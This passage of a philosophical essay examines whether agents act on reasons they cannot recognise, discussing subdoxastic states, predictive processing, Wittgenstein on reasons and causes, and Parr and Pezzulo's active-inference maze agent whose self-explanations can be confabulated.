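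Smithies separates access from integration by imagining two people who each believe that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is mistaken. The first is disposed to judge that English has the rule, but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. This seems irrational, which Smithies takes to show that she believes English has the rule even though her representation of it is isolated. The second is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but not to judge that English has the rule. This also seems irrational, because she would be drawing a conclusion from a premise she does not affirm. Smithies therefore counts her representation of the rule as subdoxastic, however well integrated it is.

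Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that these descriptions leave out too much. Perhaps something is interfering with the first person's inference. Smithies also appeals to people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse but hold this belief in isolation from much else that they believe. Malmgren notes that such delusions very plausibly arise when normal functions are impaired, so the belief may be the kind that normally connects with other beliefs but is obstructed in this case. If the isolation were instead part of how a healthy human mind is built, it would be much less clear that the person was irrational. Malmgren doubts that rationality requires operations we could perform only by substantially reconfiguring our minds.

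In effect, she treats integration as Stich treated access, allowing that a state can have it in principle while something blocks it in practice. The objection is fair, and it leaves open which of the marks is essential. For a theory of reasons, the most important case is the person whose representation is integrated but inaccessible. Malmgren thinks such states exist, although she doesn't call them beliefs. If a representation of the friend's position fed freely into Ana's plans, even though she would never judge that he was there, it would be a good candidate for a reason she could not recognise.

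Access, as Smithies understands it, also guarantees less than the recognition claim requires. If you ask Ana where her former friend is, she may say at once that he is on the right, yet sincerely deny that this is why she went left. She would then have access to her belief without recognising it as her reason. Likewise, one of Hess's men might look again, agree that the pupils are larger, and deny that their size affected his preference.

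### Persons and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations of what a person does from explanations of how the parts of her body and brain make it possible. Philosophers call these the personal and subpersonal levels. A person asked how she can tell that what she feels is pain soon runs out of answers, although a physiologist may be able to say a great deal about her nerves. "She was looking for her platform" explains Ana's behaviour at the personal level, while an account of how her visual system locates edges is subpersonal.

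The levels are easy to confuse because scientists often describe the parts in terms borrowed from the whole. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, compare this with explaining how a research team solved a problem that no member could have solved alone. We understand how the team succeeded once we know who did which part and how the team combined the results. Some theories of vision divide up the work of seeing in the same way. As Ana's former friend walks away, his image on her retina shrinks, but he doesn't appear to shrink. On these theories, her visual system infers his size from the angle he takes up on the retina and his apparent distance.

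Ana does not make this inference herself. Ludwig and Munroe quote Michael Rescorla's remark that even a painter who notices the light reaching her eye has no access to her visual system's inference from retinal stimulation to colour. They go further and argue that nobody makes it. Whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Ana doesn't, so the inference would require a small agent inside her who did. That agent would need concepts such as angle, distance and multiplication, and the general abilities that come with them. It would also need preferences, because beliefs function to guide action in the light of preferences. A part of the visual system has a function, as the heart and lungs do, but having a function does not give it goals.

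Dennett suggested that positing small agents is harmless as long as each is made up of simpler ones. Ludwig and Munroe reply that even an unintelligent agent needs concepts to draw a simple inference. They add that if we can explain how these agents work without assuming that their parts make inferences, we could have explained Ana's vision the same way. They conclude that visual processes share the structure of reasoning but are not reasoning, and that the comparison is still useful for predicting illusions.

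Stich would disagree, because he thinks inference below the level of belief is quite likely. But the visual process doesn't give Ana a reason on either view, because she isn't the one who accepts its premises, if it has any.

### A rule in plain words

English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus". A linguist could explain this with the rule that adjectives of size come before adjectives of colour. Suppose, as Stich does for the sake of argument, that native speakers store such rules. The rule would then help explain why Ana tells a tourist to look for "a big red bus". She mentions the size and colour to help the tourist find the bus. But the rule would not be her reason for putting the words in that order, and she probably has no reason for it.

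A student who has memorised the same rule from a textbook pauses, remembers that size comes before colour, and says "big red bus". The rule is part of her reason for choosing that order. If her teacher told her that the textbook had the order backwards, she would start saying "red big bus", whereas Ana would keep saying "big red bus" and think the teacher was wrong.

The same sentence states the rule that the student follows and the rule that Ana's language system stores, but the rule is a reason only for the student. Being expressible in words is therefore not enough to make something a reason, even when the words capture exactly what an internal state represents. This does not settle whether the expressibility claim is true.

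To recognise the rule in the relevant sense, Ana would have to accept, from her own point of view, that she put "big" first because size comes before colour. Agreeing with the linguist is not enough. She may be persuaded that her speech follows the rule, and even that her brain stores it, but she would be accepting this on the linguist's evidence, as she might accept a doctor's account of her thyroid.

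### Brains that test hypotheses

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference from effects on the nerves to their causes in the world. Recent theories known as predictive processing develop this idea. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and registers any mismatch. It can reduce the mismatch by revising its predictions or by moving the body so that the predictions come true. Active inference, the theory behind Parr and Pezzulo's artificial agent, is closely related.

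These theories use the word "hypothesis" for something inside the agent, such as an estimate of where an edge is. An internal hypothesis represents how things may be and helps to produce perception or action. It differs from a hypothesis about behaviour. An observer who says that Ana stepped aside because her visual system estimated the position of the board's edge is offering a hypothesis about her behaviour that mentions an internal one. This explanation may be true, and it is in plain English, but it doesn't give Ana's reason for stepping aside.

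Movement is a stranger example. Predictive theories hold that we move by generating false predictions about our bodies, which our reflexes then make true (Yon, Heyes and Press, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, 2020). On this view, when Ana points at the board, her brain first predicts that her arm is already up. In words, the prediction would be "my arm is up", but Ana believes that her arm is by her side. It would also be an odd reason for raising her arm, since someone who thought her arm was already up would see no need to raise it.

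Other internal hypotheses are closer to ordinary beliefs. Dewhurst's *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* (2017) discusses Jakob Hohwy's example of a cat moving behind an obstacle, so that different parts of it come into view at different times. A higher-level prediction of a whole cat makes sense of these changing glimpses, and it resembles the belief that a cat is there. Dewhurst points out, though, that predictions low in the brain's hierarchy concern edges and gradients of light, and that predictions at every level assign probabilities, whereas we usually think of someone as either believing a thing or not. Ana's brain may contain a higher-level prediction like that of the cat, that the board lists the platforms. If she would affirm it when asked, and it combines freely with her other beliefs, then it passes both of Stich's tests, and she can act in the light of it.

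### Whether these theories leave room for desires

A consideration attracts an agent only if it bears on something she wants or cares about. Some defenders of predictive processing have described a "desert landscape" with no separate states of wanting. In an example Yon and colleagues use, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry in the future.

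One objection to predictive theories is that when a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas an unmet desire calls for the world to change. A single state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. Predictive theories try to solve this by supposing that the brain gives little weight to sensory evidence about the hand until the movement has made the prediction true. But people can watch their own movements as they make them, and can correct a reach when something disturbs it. Addiction raises a further difficulty, because people sometimes feel strongly compelled to take a drug they do not expect to enjoy.

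Andy Clark, in *Beyond desire?* (2019), replies that predictive theories can accommodate desires as webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about actions. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), summarise an objection by Colin Klein to views of this kind. Suppose someone drinks because she predicts that she drinks water when thirsty. She has to keep this prediction despite evidence that she is thirsty and not drinking, or she could resolve the mismatch by dropping the prediction instead of drinking. Yet she has to drop it when she learns that the water is contaminated. She could build that exception into the prediction, but she would need countless others. If she has desires as well as beliefs, she can simply come to prefer a bottled drink.

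Junker and colleagues argue that this debate has conflated two kinds of theory. In older models, expectations of favourable outcomes drive action, and nothing else plays the role of desire. Newer models rank possible courses of action by how well each would reduce uncertainty and bring about preferred outcomes. An agent in a newer model can believe it is in one state and want to be in another. Parr and Pezzulo need this kind of model to explain an agent's move by its preferences.

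Other defenders of active inference also deny that it eliminates desire. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the theory's mathematics contains no term for desires, and *Active Inference* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's preferences over outcomes preserve the division between belief and desire. This looks like the best reply to Yon and colleagues, but Junker and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that includes preferences can no longer claim to explain the whole mind with a single kind of state.

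Restoring preferences to the theory does not by itself restore reasons. Yon and colleagues allow that the desire-like states they defend may be subpersonal. A modeller might describe Ana's body as preferring a temperature of 37 degrees, and this could help explain why she shivers in a cold hall. But she doesn't shiver for a reason, whereas she does act for one if she puts on her coat because the hall is cold. Stich's contrast between beliefs and subdoxastic states therefore seems to have a counterpart for desire.

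Dewhurst accepts that predictive processing fits badly with the idea that beliefs and desires are parts of the brain, but he denies that everyday explanations of behaviour depend on that idea. If you know that your colleague is hungry and believes there is chocolate in the office fridge, you can predict that she will eat some. If you also know that she is kind, you may predict that she will offer you a piece. He thinks such explanations pick out real patterns in what people do and can remain in use while scientists develop new terms for what happens in the brain.

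On this view, Ana can have reasons even if her brain contains nothing but predictions. But the view faces Davidson's problem of the agent who has two reasons and acts on only one. Ana's action fits both her wish to read the board and her wish to avoid her former friend, so the relevant pattern must include what she would have done if he had not been there.

### The crooked scientist

*The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2016) rejects the comparison between the brain and someone testing hypotheses. A good scientist gives rival hypotheses a fair chance. But if you trip on the stairs, the evidence may strongly suggest that you are about to break your neck, and your brain needs to treat this as very unlikely and try to regain your balance. If the brain is a scientist at all, they say, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, which has decided in advance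 that you will stay alive. Accuracy alone would be of little use to the brain. Someone sinking in the sea with a weight tied to his feet may perceive his situation perfectly, but he needs to see that he can cut the rope.

They propose instead that we think of the whole organism as responding to affordances, the possibilities for action that its surroundings offer. Someone who is too hot, for example, finds a cold shower inviting. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) defend active inference on similar lines in *A tale of two densities*. They argue that an agent's model of how its observations arise serves to select and control its actions, and that it is a mistake to treat the model as an inner map of the world.

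If this is right, some of the states that psychologists call hypotheses may have no content to put into words. "The edge is there" would be the psychologist's description of how Ana's body is adjusted to the board. One could still explain her steps in plain English by citing that adjustment, but the explanation would not give her reason for taking them.

Bruineberg and colleagues also claim that an agent acts with no intention or goal in mind, drawn by a lack of fit with its environment. That is believable of someone regaining her balance on the stairs, but much harder to believe of Ana if she decided at breakfast, with no board in sight to draw her, that she would check her platform on arrival. In any case, their objection concerns how brains work, whereas Parr and Pezzulo were comparing science with explaining an action. An agent whose brain is nothing like a scientist could still look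 back at what it did and test rival explanations against it.

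## An artificial agent that states reasons for its own moves

Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent looks back at its behaviour in this way when someone asks it to explain a move. The two researchers specified every part of the program, so an observer can trace each answer to what produced it, which nobody can do for Ana. The answers fit the agent's moves well, but the words that make them sound like reasons depend on which moves the agent made, not on what led it to make them.

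### The maze and the model

The maze has the shape of a T, and the agent starts in the centre, where the three arms meet. One side arm contains a reward and the other something unpleasant, but the agent doesn't know at first which is which. The remaining arm contains a cue that shows where the reward is. The agent can't leave a side arm once it has entered, so it does better to visit the cue first, much as Ana does better to read the notice board before choosing a platform. The documentation for pymdp, a software library for active inference, describes this as the best strategy in its version of the task if the cue is right more than half the time.

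Like any agent in active inference, this one has a generative model of how hidden states and its own actions produce what it observes. Its "beliefs" are probabilities the program assigns to those states and actions. The model has a fast level that changes from one step to the next and a slow level that changes only between stages of the task.

The fast level represents the maze with two states. One is the agent's location, which it controls, and the other is the context, meaning whether the reward is on the left or the right, which it doesn't control. The agent uses these states to predict what it will observe, including whether an outcome will be attractive, unpleasant or neutral. The fast level also has six states for language. One sets the order of the words, so that a sentence starting with "Please" continues with "explain" and becomes a query, while a sentence starting with "I" becomes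 an answer. It leaves gaps, which the other five states fill with words. While the agent is listening or speaking, the program fixes its maze observations as though it were in the centre with nothing happening, so it can't navigate and talk at once.

The slow level represents the current stage of the story (solving the maze, hearing the query or answering it), the first and second moves, the location of the reward, and which move the query is about. Each combination of moves predicts a policy on the fast level, and in the answering stage the slow states also predict the words. If the query is about the first move and that move was to the cue, the model predicts "did not know", "explored" and "the cue" for three different gaps in the answer.

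### Preference, curiosity and habit

Before it moves, the agent gives each policy a probability according to this formula:

ln P(policy) = ln E(policy) − G(policy) + constant

Habit enters through E, the weight a policy has regardless of its expected consequences. G, the "expected free energy", scores those consequences, and a lower score is better. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent then carries out the policy it considers most probable, given what it has observed so far.

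G is the sum of two penalties. The first measures how far the observations the agent expects under a policy diverge from those it prefers. The model represents preferences as probabilities. In Parr and Pezzulo's example, a mouse's model gives a high prior probability to finding cheese, and the mouse acts to find some. The second penalty is for ambiguity, which is high when the agent could not predict its observations well even if it knew the hidden state. Such observations give it little information about that state.

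Rearranging the formula makes the role of curiosity easier to see. The divergence from preferred observations equals minus the entropy (the unpredictability) of the expected observations, minus the average log probability that the agent's preferences give them. Once we add the ambiguity penalty, the entropy terms combine into the amount of information that the observations carry about the hidden state:

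G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

A policy scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes or is informative. Observing a fully reliable cue that distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities scores ln 2, or about 0.69, on the information term, while staying in the centre scores zero.

Preference and curiosity are harder to separate in the maze than in the formula. If the reward is reliably where the context puts it, entering a side arm reveals the context just as the cue does. An agent that meets the unpleasant outcome on the left can infer that the reward was on the right, but by then it is stuck. So the cue's advantage is partly that the agent can learn the context without risking getting stuck with the unpleasant outcome. Parr and Pezzulo also made the centre of the maze mildly aversive, which gives the agent a reason besides curiosity to leave it. Ana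 was in a similar position if she wanted both to read the board and to avoid her former friend.

In this model, E carries habit and also connects the agent's story with its moves. E depends on the slow states, so the story represented at the slow level can bias the agent towards moves that fit it. Parr and Pezzulo say that this kind of contextual bias lets them construct a narrative about why the agent chose as it did.

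### One run and two answers

At the start of the published run, the agent assigns equal probabilities to a reward on the left and on the right, and spreads most of the probability over policies that visit the cue first. It goes to the cue, which indicates the right arm. Now only one policy is likely, and the agent goes to the right arm and finds the reward. After observing itself in both places, it becomes confident that it followed this policy. The slow level then updates its beliefs about the first move, the second move and the reward's location.

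Parr and Pezzulo ran the simulation twice with the same moves. When they queried the first move, the agent answered that it had not known where the reward was, so it had explored by going to the cue. When they queried the second, it answered that it had known this and had gone to the right arm to find the reward. They checked these answers against a record of the agent's beliefs, which were evenly divided at the start and settled on the right arm after the cue. They concluded that the agent met their operational definition and had a simple form of understanding.

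During the query and the answer, the agent's beliefs about its location went through the maze again, from the centre to the cue to the right arm, although it was not moving. Parr and Pezzulo had not designed the model to do this. The replay happened because the slow level predicted the earlier moves and the fixed observations gave the agent no usable evidence against them. Hippocampal cells in rats and mice show similar sequences after the animals have run through a maze, and interrupting the brain activity in which these replays often occur impairs choices that rely on memory. Parr and Pezzulo suggest that the agent's replay could be a primitive form of episodic memory, since the agent can report it and it concerns a particular sequence of places.

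In the maze, the agent started out uncertain where the reward was, but in the replay it was confident from the first step that the reward was on the right, because that belief carried over from the end of the maze. It answered "did not know" because its model links those words to a first move towards the cue, not because it remembered being uncertain. Parr and Pezzulo could confirm from the earlier record that the answer was true, but the agent's memory of the episode no longer contained the uncertainty it reported.

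### The same answer from a habit

The published run leaves it unclear how much this matters, because the agent was uncertain and the cue did attract it by being informative. An illustrative example constructed for this report separates curiosity from habit. It groups the policies by their first move, giving three options, and compares two agents that are both uncertain about the context. The curious agent has no habits, so E is the same for every option. It gives the cue a G that is lower by 2, because going there reveals where the reward is without risking the unpleasant outcome. At most 0.69 of that gap can come from information alone, and the rest comes from avoiding a wrong guess. The habitual agent gives every option the same G but has a strong habit of going to the cue.

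| First move | Curious agent: E | Curious agent: G | Curious agent: probability | Habitual agent: E | Habitual agent: G | Habitual agent: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.333 | 1 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 2 | 0.787 |
| Left arm | 0.333 | 3 | 0.1065 | 0.1065 | 2 | 0.1065 |
| Right arm | 0.333 | 3 | 0.1065 | 0.1065 | 2 | 0.1065 |

For the curious agent, the equal values of E cancel out, and the probability of going to the cue is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻³), or about 0.79. For the habitual agent, the equal values of G cancel out and leave E unchanged. Both agents go to the cue.

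If we queried the first move, both agents would answer that they did not know where the reward was and explored, because both infer that they went to the cue. According to Parr and Pezzulo, the agent chooses the most probable word at each step, given its current beliefs about the fast states. In the answering stage, those beliefs come from the slow states, which represent the moves, the reward's location and the query, but not E or G.

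The habitual agent did not know where the reward was, but that is not why it went to the cue. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for that reason applies here, and the agent's answer cannot distinguish the two. One could reply that "explored" is still a fair description of what the agent did, since it went to the cue and learned something there.

If we change the example, the agent's answer becomes false as well as irrelevant. Suppose the agent already knows that the reward is on the right, so the cue gives it no new information. Let G be 1 for the right arm, 3 for the cue and 5 for the left arm, and let the habit be stronger, with E at 0.98 for the cue and 0.01 for each side arm. The agent still goes to the cue with a probability of about 0.93, out of habit. Asked about its first move, it would answer that it did not know where the reward was, because the slow level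 has no state that represents when the agent learned the location.

Parr and Pezzulo could repair the model by adding a slow state for the source of a move, with values for preference, curiosity and habit. But the agent would have to infer that state from its moves, and a single visit to the cue fits both curiosity and habit. To distinguish them, the agent would need several runs, including some in which it knew the context in advance. If it still went to the cue in those runs, habit would be the better explanation, just as Ana's left turns in stations with the board on the right would be evidence of habit. Alternatively, the program could give the slow level direct access to E and G, but then the agent would no longer be using its behaviour to infer why it moved.

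The repair would bring the agent closer to Parr and Pezzulo's own description of explanation, in which rival hypotheses represent reasons and each predicts a different course of action. In the published model, each hypothesis combines a pair of moves with a location of the reward. These hypotheses predict different courses of action only because they describe them. The agent infers what it did, and the sentence supplies a reason that usually goes with doing it.

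### Answering when nothing happened

Parr and Pezzulo also ran a simulation that started with the query. The agent had never been in the maze, or had no memory of it, but they asked it to explain its move and gave it two chances to answer.

During the query, the agent was uncertain about both the context and its moves. It was confident only that it had started in the centre. It gave a slightly higher probability to having left by the third step, since most of its plausible policies involve leaving. The side arms became more probable over time because the agent can enter them but never leave.

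The agent first said that it had not known where the reward was, but also that it had gone straight to the reward in the left arm. These claims conflict because, in the agent's model, a first move directly to the reward is evidence that the agent knew where to go. The slow level normally keeps the parts of an answer consistent, but here it had no settled account of the moves until the agent had heard itself speak.

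In its second explanation, the agent treated its own words as evidence. It accepted that the reward had been on the left and that it hadn't known this, and concluded that it had guessed wrong. The agent made its story consistent by replacing one false claim, that it had gone to the reward, with another, that it had missed it.

The agent could not decline to answer. It always chose the most probable word, however small its lead. Suppose it gives the left arm a probability of 0.51 and the right arm 0.49. It says "left", just as it would at 0.99, then hears its own unqualified answer and becomes more confident that the reward was there. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the successful run. The agent became more confident that the reward was on the right after hearing itself say so, although it had received no new information from the maze.

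The agent's acceptance of an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is right, which bears on the recognition claim. The agent became more confident in its story after the answer, and this could be seen as a primitive form of acceptance, but it also came to accept an explanation of moves it never made.

### Constrained confabulation

Parr and Pezzulo define insight as a veridical inference about the causes of one's behaviour, but they also propose that it is a kind of confabulation, constrained to varying degrees by data. They compare this with the idea that perception is constrained hallucination, since we call a perceptual inference a hallucination when sensory signals do not constrain it. They reserve "confabulation" on its own for an explanation that data do not constrain at all. They cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people infer the explanations of their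 own behaviour much as they infer those of other people's. Parr and Manohar (2025) later used the phrase *Constrained confabulation* as the title of a commentary on a paper about brains that study themselves.

The simulations support part of this proposal. The same model produced accurate answers after going through the maze and a fictional account when it had not, with its answering mechanism intact in both cases. Parr and Pezzulo compare the agent that never entered the maze to a patient whose brain can no longer pass a memory of an event to the areas that report it. They note that confabulation in humans occurs when disease disrupts connections between the frontal and temporal lobes and deeper structures. The parallel is suggestive, although they simulated a missing episode rather than brain damage.

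The habitual agent shows that "constrained by data" can mean two things. Data about its moves constrain its answer well, and it correctly reports that it went to the cue. But no data constrain whether it cites curiosity or habit, because the model does not represent that choice. If confabulation is a sincere explanation that is not based on what produced the behaviour, the agent confabulates its reason even though it accurately reports what it did, and better memory of the maze would not prevent this.

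The curious agent presents a subtler problem because its answer is true: it did go to the cue because it did not know where the reward was. But it would have given the same answer if it had gone there out of habit, so the answer's truth depends on Parr and Pezzulo having built an agent that usually visits the cue to explore. We might trust the answer for that reason, as we might trust a guidebook that says people stop at notice boards to look up their trains, but we would then be relying on knowledge about visits to the cue in general.

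### Whether the moves cause the explanation

Parr and Pezzulo also address the worry that the agent's inferences rely on conditional probabilities, which do not show which of two things causes the other. A wet pavement raises the probability that it has rained, just as rain raises the probability of a wet pavement. Judea Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes cause from effect by what would happen if someone intervened. Seeding the clouds would change the probability of a wet pavement, but hosing down the pavement would not change the probability of rain.

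Parr and Pezzulo write that, by this standard, the policy is associated with the explanation that the fast level puts into words but does not cause it. In the agent's model, the slow states predict both the moves and the words, so if we held the slow states fixed and changed the policy, the words would stay the same. They add that the slow states do cause the policy, so the explanation at that level helps to bring about the behaviour it is meant to explain. This faintly resembles Velleman's view that agents act so as to make sense to themselves.

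But these remarks are about the causal structure of the agent's model, and the running program works somewhat differently. In the program, the agent's moves do affect its answers, through what it observes. If we forced it into the right arm on its first move, it would observe itself there, infer a different first move, and answer differently. In the published run, the belief that it went to the cue first cannot have caused that move, because the slow level formed the belief only after the maze stage. Before that, the slow states could at most have biased its choice.

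The more serious gap is between the agent's answer and what caused the move. E and G affect the agent's words only by affecting where it goes. To test whether its answers are faithful, one would have to vary E and G while keeping the moves the same, as in the constructed example, and check whether the answers changed too.

### What the designers supplied

In a footnote, Parr and Pezzulo ask for hypotheses that one can translate into a verbal explanation. In their model, they did the translating themselves. They wrote the sentence frames, chose the words for the gaps, and decided which moves go with "explored". That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but the agent's fluency is therefore no evidence that its internal states were already reasons that only had to be put into words. Parr and Pezzulo could as easily have paired a move to the cue with "I always go there", and the agent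 would have said that after every visit.

They also chose which hypotheses the agent would consider. Someone explaining Ana's detour faces an open-ended list of possibilities and has to judge which are worth considering. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that no framework in cognitive science, including active inference, has explained how a mind works out what is relevant. If so, a larger vocabulary alone would not enable the maze agent to explain itself in a railway station.

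Parr and Pezzulo deliberately left "I don't know" out of the agent's possible answers because they assumed that people believe they know why they acted as they did. They suggest adding it in later work, since it could prevent some of the agent's spurious explanations. They don't expect this to be easy, because the agent would have to infer how much it knows, and people are poor at judging their own performance even on very simple tasks. Without such an answer, the agent also can't say anything like Anscombe's "no particular reason", so it has to give a reason for everything it did and for some things it didn't do.

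The paper does not claim to have solved the philosophical problem of understanding, and describes its agent as one that "appears to understand its actions". It presents the agent in the hope of helping others work out what current operational definitions leave out. Judging by the habitual agent, one thing they omit is a requirement that the answer change when the cause of the move changes.

Another candidate comes from *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts living organisms with generative AI systems that learn passively. An organism's generative model has to control the interactions that keep the organism alive, which ties the model to the body and its surroundings. The maze agent acts, and its model predicts the consequences of its moves. But no life depends on its reaching the reward, so on a demanding version of this view, its "did not know" would be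 a superficial imitation of Ana's.

### Later proposals

In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) propose an architecture for AI systems that explain their own decisions. They start from an explicit generative model, whose parts are labelled so that someone who understands such models can see what each part contributes. They then add higher levels that take the conclusions of lower levels as data. A system may see a tree without representing that it is seeing one. A higher level would let the system assess the seeing itself. In the model they build on, one level selects actions, another directs attention, and a third represents where attention is directed.

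This comes closer to what the habitual agent lacks, because Albarracin and colleagues want the system to infer the states of mind behind its choices as well as the choices themselves. Whether it would succeed depends on what information the higher level receives from the lower one. If the higher level received only estimates of the agent's location and the context, it could not distinguish curiosity from habit. It would need some record of how much E and G had each contributed to the choice.

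They also suggest that a large language model could translate the system's internal states into ordinary language. That would remove the need for hand-written sentences, but it would bring back part of the problem they set out to solve, since they class language models as black boxes. People might be able to inspect the generative model but not how its states were turned into words. Their paper describes a design and does not test how well such a system's reports would match its decisions.

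*Active Inference* relies on an observer to explain the agent's actions. It treats an action as explainable if someone can trace it from the agent's beliefs, through how the agent scored policies in light of its preferences, to the policy it selected. The paper presents this as a computational version of Davidson's requirement that mental states cause the action. Its example is also an agent in a T-maze with a cue, here with cheese and a shock. The paper changes parts of the agent's model and measures the agent's "empowerment", roughly how much its actions influence what it can expect to observe.

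An observer with this kind of access could tell the curious agent from the habitual one by looking at E and G. She would understand the visit to the cue better than the agent that made it, and could say in plain English that it went there out of habit. For this agent at least, the better explanation is one that it could neither give nor check. *Active Inference* holds that an agent's rationality is guaranteed given its model, so odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions. This need not make all the agent's behaviour rational in any demanding sense. If almost any behaviour would be reasonable under some set of beliefs and preferences, finding a set that fits shows little. The observer learns something because she can look at the states that actually produced the behaviour.

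*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (Chamberlin, 2023) applies Parr and Pezzulo's idea to a treatment that assumes a client's symptom makes sense given some implicit belief about the world. In one example, a frightened child complains of a stomach ache and stays home from school without knowing why. Later she can say that she was scared, and later still that there was a maths test on those days and that she avoids things when she is scared. Chamberlin holds that she constructs this explanation in stages, rather than simply reading off one that was there all along, and that once she has it she can use it to choose differently.

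In therapy, the client may begin with no explanation except that the symptom happens to her. The therapist adds the hypothesis that she produces it for a reason, and designs experiments to find that reason, such as asking her to imagine the usual situation without the symptom. Chamberlin compares this to a witness helping a police artist, because clients struggle to describe the implicit belief but can easily say what is wrong with a proposed version. He takes the maze simulations to suggest that the quality of insight varies widely and improves with memories of particular events.

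This is a lot to conclude from a few runs of one small model. The simulations show that an agent with no memory of an episode invents one, but they don't show that richer memories lead to more faithful reasons. The therapy is also like the maze agent in that its working assumption excludes the answer that there was no such reason. Chamberlin himself cites a theorem that any behaviour is optimal given some prior belief. A therapist and client can therefore expect to find a belief that makes sense of the symptom, whether or not that belief produced it. Chamberlin reports that more than half of the clients sampled lost their symptom once they had found the precise belief behind it. That would be a good reason to offer the treatment, but a new way of understanding oneself might help even if it got the history wrong.

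*The active construction of past episodes* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2026) returns to the replay that first appeared by accident and models how an active inference agent reconstructs, replays and communicates past events. For self-explanation, it would matter whether the reconstruction preserves the agent's beliefs at each step, because the maze agent's replay had overwritten its initial uncertainty.

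Parr and Pezzulo had also suggested giving the agent's explanation to a second agent, to see whether it would then solve the maze more efficiently. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines a similar question outside active inference, namely what makes one person's directions useful to another who can see only part of the route. This usefulness is worth measuring, but it does not show whether the speaker has given its real reason. A newcomer would learn from the habitual agent's answer that there is a cue worth visiting, and would do just as well with that answer as with the curious agent's.

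## Whether the agent's agreement shows what its reason was

Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent came to accept an account of moves it had never made, so its acceptance was no evidence that the account was true. People usually give each other's word more weight. If Ana says she went left to look at the notice board, her colleague will probably believe her without asking for evidence from similar cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought this deference was part of what we mean by "reason". If he was right, agreement does more than indicate what someone's reason was, and there is a strong argument for the recognition claim.

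### Reasons and causes in the *Blue Book*

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein describes pointing to a piece of paper and telling a man that its colour is "red". He later orders the man to paint a red patch and asks why he chose that colour. The man gives a reason if he points to the paper and says that his patch matches it, but a cause if he says that the colour comes to mind whenever he hears the word because he once saw the paper while someone pronounced it.

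The claim about the cause is a hypothesis. It is well founded if a number of experiences agree in showing that the action regularly follows certain conditions. The painter needs no such experiences to state his reason, and Wittgenstein denies that this statement is a hypothesis. He compares it to giving the calculation by which one arrived at a result. The argument against treating reasons as causes then runs as follows:

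1. A statement of what caused an action is a hypothesis, which repeated experience can support or undermine.
2. An agent's statement of her own reason is not a hypothesis.
3. If her reason were a cause of her action, her statement of it would say what caused the action, and so would be a hypothesis.
4. Therefore, her reason is not a cause of her action.

The argument fails if "not a hypothesis" only means that the agent feels certain. A woman may be certain who her father is and not know who a masked man is, even if the masked man is her father. Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, notes that one published reconstruction of Wittgenstein's argument looks uncomfortably like this fallacy.

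Queloz thinks Wittgenstein was instead describing how we use the word "reason". On this reading, "she must know why she did it" expresses a rule that what a truthful agent gives as her reason is what we call her reason. It does not credit Ana with a good view of her own mind, just as "nobody can count to the end of the numbers" is not a comment on anyone's stamina. The rule has exceptions for insincerity and self-deception, but Queloz regards these as derivative cases that we can identify only from the wider context. Ana commits herself to the reason she gives, whereas a bystander who uses the same words is guessing.

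Better brain scanners might take this authority away from Ana. Wittgenstein imagined a man who always guesses correctly what someone else is thinking, and asked what shows that his guesses are correct. In the basic case, the other person truthfully confirms them. We would come to trust a scanner in the same way, by checking it against what people truthfully say, but this does not show that we could never trust it over Ana. People presumably first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot or cold, and they now use thermometers to correct those feelings.

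Severin Schroeder points out that a causalist could also reject the first premise, because we know some causes, such as Anscombe's mental causes, without gathering observations. Wittgenstein himself gave the example of someone who is startled by a light. Queloz replies that such cases are exceptions, whereas the causalist needs an agent to know a cause immediately whenever she knows her reason immediately. But a causalist already believes that agents do, so the rarity of cases like Wittgenstein's will not persuade her otherwise.

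On Wittgenstein's view, Ana's colleague can have a hypothesis about her reason, but Ana herself normally cannot. He can watch her for months, learn which considerations tend to sway her, and find out that he was wrong. Under Parr and Pezzulo's definition, an agent that understands its behaviour infers why it acted, just as the colleague infers why Ana acted. Wittgenstein would say that such an agent is conjecturing a cause, even if it phrases its conclusion as a reason.

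However, the *Blue Book* also allows that a stated reason may have played no part in producing the action. According to Wittgenstein, giving a reason is showing a way that leads to the action. Sometimes the agent took that way, as when the painter copied the sample. But he may have painted the patch automatically and pointed to the sample only when someone asked why. His answer then justifies his choice of colour after the fact, by citing a normative reason but not a motivating one.

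### Freud and the patient's agreement

Wittgenstein's *Lectures on Philosophy* (1979), published from a student's notes of his 1932–33 classes, applies the contrast to Freud's theory of jokes. Freud thought a joke conceals something, such as a desire to slander someone, and so lets us express it. He claimed that psychoanalysis can find out why we laughed when we don't know ourselves.

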